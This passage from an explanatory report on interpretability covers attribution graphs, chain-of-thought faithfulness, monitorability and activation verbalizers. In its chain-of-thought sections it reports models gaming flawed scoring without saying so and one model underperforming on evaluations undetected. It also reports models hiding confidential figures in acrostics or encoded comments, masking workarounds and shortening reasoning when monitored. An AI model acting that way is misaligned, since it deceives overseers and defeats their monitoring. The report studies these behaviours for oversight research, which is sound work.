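The 0.4 comes from an error node, which represents part of the computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a cause can't be traced back past them. The other nodes are features, prompt tokens and candidate output tokens.

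Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. In the example, the rhyme feature supplies 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of the input to "rabbit". If "rabbit" supplied 0.6 of the input to the output word, the path from the rhyme feature through "rabbit" to the output word would have a strength of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

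How much to prune is a judgment about readability. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share of inputs to important nodes that the graph still explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes, but by then over 40 percent of what drives them is missing.

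### The couplet as a graph

Lindsey and colleagues traced the couplet's last word, "rabbit", back to the rhyme candidates at the line break. Simplified, the graph is:

A graph can record how a language model chooses a rhyme in a poem. In one example, the word "it" activates a feature for rhymes with "eet/it/et", which activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These lead to a feature for saying "rabbit" at the end of line two, and the model then outputs "rabbit".

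Each graph explains one output token, so the researchers made another for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In that graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break feed into features for comparisons, which raise the score of "like". The model seems to have produced "like" partly because it leads towards the word "rabbit".

They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed to fit. When they suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. They tried the "green" change at each position, and it affected the last word only when made at the line break. This is useful evidence because a change that merely forced the model to write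 "green" should also have worked at other positions.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. One line listed as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature evidently stands for something a little broader than the word itself.

Interventions of this kind are a weak test of the individual edges. Ameisen and colleagues note that when they hold the attention patterns fixed, a change to one feature is almost bound to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the prediction and the experiment use the same linear arithmetic. Effects further along the chain are the real test. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off, which is good but far from perfect, and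 the predictions get much worse over many layers. The researchers also often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changes, probably because the graph contains only part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the couplet and the Dallas question. Even for those prompts, the graphs explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

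Unexplained error is one reason. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7 percent. Some cases are much worse than this average. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but they could not trace why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

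Frozen attention is a more basic problem. The graph shows what each attention head copied but not why it copied from that position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", which the graph attributes to the earlier "Sally". The graph omits that the head attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. With a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside the right option. It misses the more interesting step, how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the selection of where to attend. If the rhyme transfer that Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B depends on where those five heads attend, an attribution graph of that model would have the same gap.

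The graphs also normally show only active features. Sometimes the important event is one feature suppressing another, and researchers will miss it unless they already suspect it and add the inactive feature by hand.

Finally, each graph is valid for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general feature for saying "during" in twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism without sharing any nodes. The researchers can also compute connections between features without using a particular prompt, but many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice.

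Building and reading these graphs takes a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. This training is done once per model, but the reading has to be done for each prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Studying the rhyme question alone can take less work. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues changed the rhymes of many models by steering, without building any graphs.

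### Graphs made of neurons

The error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the model. A graph built directly from the model's neurons has no error nodes. The objection has been that such a graph would need far too many nodes. Testing this requires a way to score circuits.

Arora and colleagues score a circuit by freezing every node outside it at its average activation and running what remains. For the "parents" example, let m be how far the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one:

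faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m with every node frozen) ÷ (m of the whole model − m with every node frozen)

A perfectly faithful circuit scores 1. This is narrower than the general sense of "faithful", because a circuit can score 1 while every label on it is wrong. Completeness uses the same formula but freezes the circuit and lets everything else run, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose the whole model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8, and freezing every node gives 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95. If the model still gives 2 with the circuit frozen, completeness is 0.5, so other parts can do much of the same job and the circuit is not the full explanation.

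A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it as compact as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, which mix the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits, and it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used by the older method.

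Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but they used a cruder method, zeroing neurons below a cutoff, and they scored readability as well as size. Both results can be right. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with a yes-or-no answer, and 200 neurons are still a lot to read. Neurons also don't solve the attention problem, since Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns too. There is also reason for some caution about the scores, because Miller and others, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that such scores can change a lot with small details of how one switches parts off.

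### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose graph is simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others. The circuits these models needed to reach a given accuracy on a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

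Their circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and they can explain all of it. An early MLP block computes two numbers at each quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the kind of mark. This is the string-closing program from the start of the section, recovered from the weights. Unlike the Claude graphs, it includes why the head attends where it does.

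An explanation at this level can predict mistakes. Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, so a higher average means deeper nesting. In 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1. But in 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, less than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and they found that both it and ordinary models of similar ability did.

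*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines models at the level of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that the same tests find far fewer such weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

However, sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still unsolved. Explaining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, even though these circuits were among the simplest. For now, anyone studying a deployed model has to work with one that nobody designed to be readable, but Gao and colleagues have early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned maps between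 the activations of the two.

### Automating the reading

Before a person can read an attribution graph, someone has to label the features and group similar ones into supernodes, such as one "Texas" node for several Texas-related features. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand and found no automatic method good enough. Several groups have since automated the labeling and grouping.

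Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used fixed rules to group features by their responses to a small set of prompts about the relevant concepts. They checked the groups with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the labelled groups did better than random groups and groups of equal influence.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons in a graph into supernodes according to which words of the prompt activated them and which output words they raised or lowered. A language model writes a label for each of these profiles, and a second model scores the label by trying to predict the profile from it. On a hand-made graph of the Dallas question, the language model's labels scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's. The comparison favours the model,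 because its labels were the best of 20 attempts, picked by the same score. Switching off the supernode labelled "Dallas Texas" changed the output, cutting the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raising "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the simplest method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the output words the feature makes more likely, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. The same work takes a researcher one or two hours. The method found a supernode for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, which is decent evidence that the step exists. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and could easily guess that "Texas" ought to be there, but it has to build the group from real features, and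 suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely.

This isn't evidence about the edges, because the method ignores them. GPT-5 mini also isn't given any feature's layer or position, so in effect it only sorts labels. On arithmetic, where the structure matters more, Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to show the known mechanism.

When labelling takes little effort, researchers can search many graphs for ones worth reading. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another model pick out ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, river features were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", though the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues interpret this as planning, but the features might only have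 helped to choose "Fork", since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river.

### The words on the nodes

Without labels, the couplet's graph would show only numbered features joined by weighted arrows. The arrows are computed, but a person or a language model wrote the labels, such as "rabbit" and "rhymes with 'it'", after looking at examples. A readable graph is therefore already partly text. Arora and colleagues argue that people would need language models for this labeling even if they had completely reverse-engineered a model into clean units.

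Interventions such as suppressing a node test what the node does, but they can't show whether its label is right, because the result would be the same under any label. A slightly wrong label can change how someone interprets the graph. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a sum ending in 5, because the texts that activated it tended to continue that way. In fact, it responds when the model is adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is an earlier step in the calculation. They could correct the label because they had measured the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody has a comparable list of every text that could activate a feature labeled "rabbit".

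## Text the model writes about itself

A self-report is a model's own statement, in its ordinary output, about what it is computing or why it answered as it did. Self-reports are by far the easiest format to obtain, because they are already in English and nobody needs the model's weights or activations to get them. But they can be wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is not how it computed the sum.

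### Reasoning on paper and explaining afterwards

Haiku gave that account when asked, after it had answered. A chain of thought is a different kind of self-report because the model writes it first and then uses it to produce the answer.

Information in a transformer moves only to later layers and positions. A result that appears in layer 30 can get back to layer 5 only if the model outputs it as a token and reads that token as new input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text. If a model multiplies two long numbers by writing out the partial products, its later tokens depend on the written digits, so the chain of thought is a readable part of the computation.

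When a model is asked afterward how it did a sum, it can produce an explanation from what its training text contains about how people do sums. The explanation might still be accurate, since attention can reach the states at earlier positions, but the model's answer to the sum doesn't depend on it.

Even a chain of thought records little of the model's computation. Each token carries at most 17 bits, a tiny fraction of what one activation can hold. If the model can solve the problem in a single pass, the text before the answer may have no effect on the answer.

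In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, they considered the reasoning post hoc. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that, by this measure, faithfulness increased with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then declined. The paper's title hints at a problem with the measure. A model that can already answer the question will give the same answer however the text is altered, so a good score may only mean that the model can't do the task unaided. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works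 inside.

### The hint experiments

Another way to test a chain of thought is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer in the prompt's worked examples was always "(A)". In another, the prompt suggested a particular answer. The models shifted towards the suggested answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their reasoning gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the new answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes in its history of these tests that the reasoning did not mention the planted influence.

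Later experiments turned this into a score. Researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 5 of those 20. The score is 25 percent.

Reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, acknowledge what influenced their answers more often than ordinary chat models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans planted cues in multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the same company's non-reasoning model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint, including one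 that presented the answer as improperly obtained. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it used 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in environments with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. In most of these, the model exploited the flaw on over 99 percent of prompts and mentioned doing so on under 2 percent.

*Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 has now scored 59, 39, 94.6 and under 2 percent on tests of roughly the same thing, so it would be a mistake to quote any one of these figures as its faithfulness.

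Hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for the same fault without them, for example by asking two yes-or-no questions that should have opposite answers. A model sometimes answers both the same way and gives a different argument for each, so at least one argument can't be the real reason. Models that write long reasoning do this less often, but they still do it.

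*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model used. This seems right, since an omission isn't a false claim and nobody expects a few hundred words to list everything that affected a computation. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that used a hint while falsely writing "I don't see any hints in this question."

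The distinction matters less to someone trying to catch bad behaviour, because a true account that leaves out that behaviour doesn't help them.

### Can a monitor tell what the model did?

The measure for this practical question is monitorability, which is how well an observer, usually another language model, can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current tests. Astra performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what Astra did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. The monitor may have to detect whether a hint changed Astra's answer, identify the steps Astra took, or recognise an attempt to cheat on a coding task. OpenAI varies whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or all of these.

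The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the honest ones.

Monitors that could read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and the gap narrows when both models write at length. Two tests are more worrying because the gap persists even when the reasoning is long. In one, on health queries, a patient's opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gives a rationale that appears independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues saw the same behavior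 in 2023 in much less capable models. In the other, a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding things. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. When monitors saw everything, Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol.

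This is probably largely because Astra needs to write less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model on questions that it must answer in a single token, with no written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four. The tests were too easy to show how long a task Astra can do this way, so the analysis added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate is therefore rough, though the system card also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute that suggests about a tenfold increase. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also solves more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models. Anthropic reported in June that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was already somewhat denser and harder to interpret.

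Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, treated low control as a safeguard because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. The test gives a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. By September, that safeguard had largely gone. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent.

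In one example from the system card, models were asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the instruction and then named William Clark anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and then gave the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similarly done arithmetic silently while copying a sentence about a painting.

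OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If a task is too hard for Astra to do without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning still has to appear somewhere. A monitor built for one set of sabotage tests, which could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning, missed almost nothing. But when told to, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes shortened its reasoning when a monitor was merely mentioned.

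OpenAI's launch announcement understates the decline. It describes the decline as a finding from tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, but the system card reports one in ordinary tests too. OpenAI doesn't expect the trend to reverse by itself. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over the text. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

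A model can also leave important things unwritten. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

### Asking a model what is in its activations

If someone asks a model what it is thinking about, the answer is hard to check because usually nobody knows the truth independently. Lindsey (2025) got around this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known thought into the model.

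He steered the model with a direction for a concept such as "oceans" and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report an injection and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials, according to *Introspection or entropy?*. That figure is for the most favourable layer and injection strength.

False alarms matter as much as hits, because a model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection but its answers would be uninformative. Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with many different prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and found moderate hit rates and no false alarms. The ability was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character that developers train into it, which suggests that this later training largely brings out the ability.

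A "yes" from such a model is informative, but a "no" is very weak evidence that there was no injection. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 20 percent and no false alarms, and researchers inject a concept in 50 of 100 runs. The model detects 10 of the injections and answers "no" in the other 90 runs, 40 of which had an injection. After a "no", the chance that there was an injection is therefore 44 percent, barely below the 50 percent chance before the model answered.

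A model's ability to name an injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because steering with an "oceans" direction makes a model more likely to write about oceans whether or not it has noticed anything. The case for introspection therefore depends on the model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection. *Introspection or entropy?* raises another possible explanation for that answer. The disturbance might just make the model's output more random, which would make a very unlikely answer like "yes" more likely. Runs without an injection can't rule this out, since they contain no disturbance. A better control is to inject the concept and ask an unrelated question to which the answer is plainly "no". If "yes" becomes more common there as well, the model isn't reporting on its state.

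Large open models can often detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it, and their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The resulting report is partly true and partly confabulated, and readers can't tell from the wording which part is true.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is less open to the randomness objection. He put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model answered that it had not. If he also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often answered that it had, and made up a reason. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. Some self-reports evidently draw on internal states, but the made-up reason shows that other parts of the same report can be false.

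Training can improve these reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B, a fairly small model, to report injected concepts, and the model then identified concepts that were not in its training data, such as "volcano". Models trained to explain activations also tend to explain their own best. But a model that has learned to detect injected concepts may still be unable to report the states that arise when it adds two numbers or plans a rhyme. Lindsey considers the ability to introspect highly unreliable and dependent on context.

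### Text or vectors as the working format

Someone designing a model, rather than interpreting an existing one, can choose whether its intermediate results pass through text at all. To an engineer, text is a strange bottleneck, because the model reduces thousands of numbers to one token, discards the rest, and then looks up a new list of numbers for that token.

Latent reasoning removes the bottleneck. In its current form, the idea goes back to *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024), which introduced a method called Coconut. Coconut feeds the model's final activation back in as the next input, without converting it to a token. Hao and colleagues started with a model trained on written reasoning and replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages.

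Their results with GPT-2, a small model, were mixed:

| Task | Accuracy with written reasoning | Accuracy with Coconut | Average tokens or silent steps, written vs Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 vs 8 |
| Logic puzzles that need planning | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 vs 14 |

Silent reasoning probably helps with planning because a vector can keep several candidate branches open until some fail, whereas a written step commits the model to one. On mathematics, the silent version was shorter but clearly worse. It is also awkward to train, because the model has to compute each silent step before it can start the next. Written reasoning is already in the training example, so a transformer can process every position at once.

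By 2026 a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, was using a related idea called recurrent depth, in which the model passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. If Llama 3 8B ran its middle 16 layers three times instead of once, each token would get 64 layers of computation instead of 32, from the same weights. The model would still write a chain of thought, but it could do twice as many consecutive steps between tokens.

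Architecture may have contributed to Astra's decline in monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that it doesn't account for the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. But the other part of the problem is the ability to do without written reasoning, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. It would also be surprising if more silent computation per token made no difference to how much a model has to write.

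The same choice comes up when several models work together. Normally, one model writes a message in English, token by token, and another reads it. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (ICML 2025), Ramesh and Li had models exchange activations instead. They ran model A on its prompt up to a middle layer and took the activation at the last token. They then paused model B partway through its forward pass, combined A's activation with B's, for instance by adding them or replacing B's with A's, and let B continue. On coordination games and reasoning benchmarks, this did up to 27 percent better than exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the compute.

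Sending an activation saves compute because A needs only part of one forward pass to produce it, compared with about 100 for a 100-token message. The 27 percent figure is a best case. Models with different internal conventions may also need an adapter, a small trained map from one model's activations to the other's, whereas any language model can read English.

The bigger loss is that nobody can read the messages. If two agents agree in English to falsify a test result, the log will contain the agreement, and a person or an inexpensive monitor can find it. If they exchange activations, the log will contain lists of 4,096 numbers. Probes and lenses would still work on them, but investigators would have to know what to look for, and they would lose the only format in which an untrained reader can easily see an unexpected plan.

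That seems a lot to give up for speed in any system that people need to supervise. It may be reasonable for a narrow component whose outcome is easy to check. But keeping the text doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative, as Astra's sunlit desk shows. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading chains of thought. It has also promised not to accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit without new evidence that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

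## Text translated from activations

Self-reports cover only what a model writes. A verbalizer translates the model's activations into text, so researchers can use it on a state in the middle of a word or on a model that gives evasive answers. Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model. To build one, researchers have to feed a vector into a model that normally takes text, then train it to describe vectors even though no dataset pairs vectors with correct descriptions.

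### Putting a vector where a word goes

Llama 3 8B looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, which is the same length as an activation from any of the model's layers. Researchers can therefore put an activation into a prompt in place of an embedding. For example, they write a prompt with a question mark as a placeholder, followed by a request to summarise the message. They let the model look up the question mark's embedding, then overwrite it with the activation. The forward pass continues as usual. Attention copies information from the placeholder to later positions, just as it would from a word, and the tokens the model then generates are the description.

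The activation has the right number of entries but usually the wrong length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to one fixed length, much longer than a typical embedding. As a rule of thumb, they use about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the target layer. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. This is plausible because each block adds its output to the residual stream, and an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

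Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the activation to the placeholder's own state after the second layer instead of overwriting anything:

new state = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's state, v is the activation and ‖ ‖ means length. Suppose a model has two numbers per state, with h = (0, 5) and v = (6, 8). The formula shrinks v from length 10 to h's length, 5, which gives (3, 4). Adding this to h gives the new state, (3, 9). Karvonen and colleagues had first tried replacing the state at this layer instead of adding to it, but the states at the placeholder grew 100,000-fold during training.

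### Verbalizers without training

In 2024, two groups showed that an ordinary model can describe some of its own activations without being trained to. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) choose the prompt around the placeholder to suit the question. To find out what a state refers to, they write three names, each followed by a one-line description, and then the placeholder. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the placeholder stands for.

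They tried this on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model, taking the state from one early layer after another:

| Layer | What the generated description refers to |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

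The state at "Wales" at first represents Wales, then takes in the earlier words layer by layer. The lenses work badly in early layers, so they would miss this. But the last description includes the years 1961 to 1997, which may never have been in the state. Once a state identifies Diana, the layers after the placeholder can supply her dates from the model's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later computation can add information.

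They also compared the method with probes on 12 tasks, such as getting a country's currency from the hidden state at the country's name. The method did significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. It named a company's chief executive correctly 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. But the scoring favored the method, because its answer counted as right if it appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of layer at which to insert the vector, whereas the probe got one guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, very few for training a probe.

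Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a similar method on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They put the activation into five placeholders in a row and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They noticed that the model often kept going after it had run out of things to report. If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state might contain all of that or only the mountain. Their relevancy score helps to separate the two:

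relevancy of a word = its probability with the activation inserted − its probability without it

Both probabilities are conditional on the preceding words of the description. In an invented example, "Mount" might have a probability of 0.6 with the activation and 0.001 without it, so it scores about 0.6. After "popular tourist", "attraction" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.88 without it, so it scores 0.02. "Attraction" may still be accurate, but the activation had almost no effect on whether it appeared.

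To check the descriptions against known facts, Chen and colleagues used scenes from text-based games and asked about an object's condition at the end. Given the true condition and a false one, the model picked the true one 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the layer. That matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples, which is respectable for a method with no training, but guessing would get about 50 percent.

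### Training on answers from a hidden prompt

A model not trained for this task has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it is not surprising that these readings are often brittle. Training should help, but it requires examples with known answers. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first version 2024) gets them by putting the answer in a hidden instruction.

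Suppose the full prompt is "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" and the target model replies "It be blue, matey!" OpenAI's o1-preview writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as a question about the model's goal with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas". The researchers record the target's activations on "What color is the sky?" and put them into the verbalizer's input, followed by the question about the goal. They then train the verbalizer to give o1-preview's answer. The verbalizer doesn't receive the activations on "Be a pirate", but attention has already carried some of the effect of those words to the later positions.

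When the researchers always included the instruction's positions, the verbalizer could learn to read the instruction's words directly from the activations, and it then did poorly on anything new. Their final method includes the instruction only some of the time. The full training set has 16,732 items about goals, personas and facts in the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the activations come from layer 15, and the verbalizer receives them at its first layer so that it has as many layers as possible to process them.

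In the main test, the target model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The verbalizer got only the activations on the user's messages. GPT-4 got the entire visible conversation, including the target's replies, but identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points less often. SelfIE trailed the trained verbalizer by 77.3 points. In one case, the target hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. GPT-4 couldn't distinguish them, but the verbalizer gave details that pointed to Shannon. The activations evidently contained information that the visible conversation did not, but the target had just been given the name "Claude Shannon", so the verbalizer may have recovered only hidden text and nothing that the target inferred.

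*LatentQA* used a fairly narrow kind of question for training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists as one limitation that the learned translation may not carry over well to other material.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that researchers train on many kinds of question in the hope that it will answer new ones. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. About 64,000 came from *LatentQA*, and another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true, from seven existing datasets. For the remaining 600,000, the oracle received activations from a stretch of ordinary text and had to predict the words just before or just after it. These last examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they need.

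Training on more varied examples helped. The full mixture did best in ten of 12 combinations of model and test. In a separate check on Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the number of examples at 400,000 but used 60 percent of them for predicting nearby words. The oracle improved on most tests, even though it was trained on fewer questions and answers.

One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Each copy had one secret word. The experimenters demanded the word, recorded the model's activations as it processed the demand, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Its correct answers had to come from the activations, because the word wasn't in the prompt and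 the oracle was a copy of the original Gemma, which hadn't been trained on the secrets.

Still, at 21 percent, the oracle missed about four words in five, and it gives wrong answers as readily as right ones because its training never rewarded it for expressing doubt. It did noticeably better with a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's turn, than with all of them. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't easily tell which activation to use.

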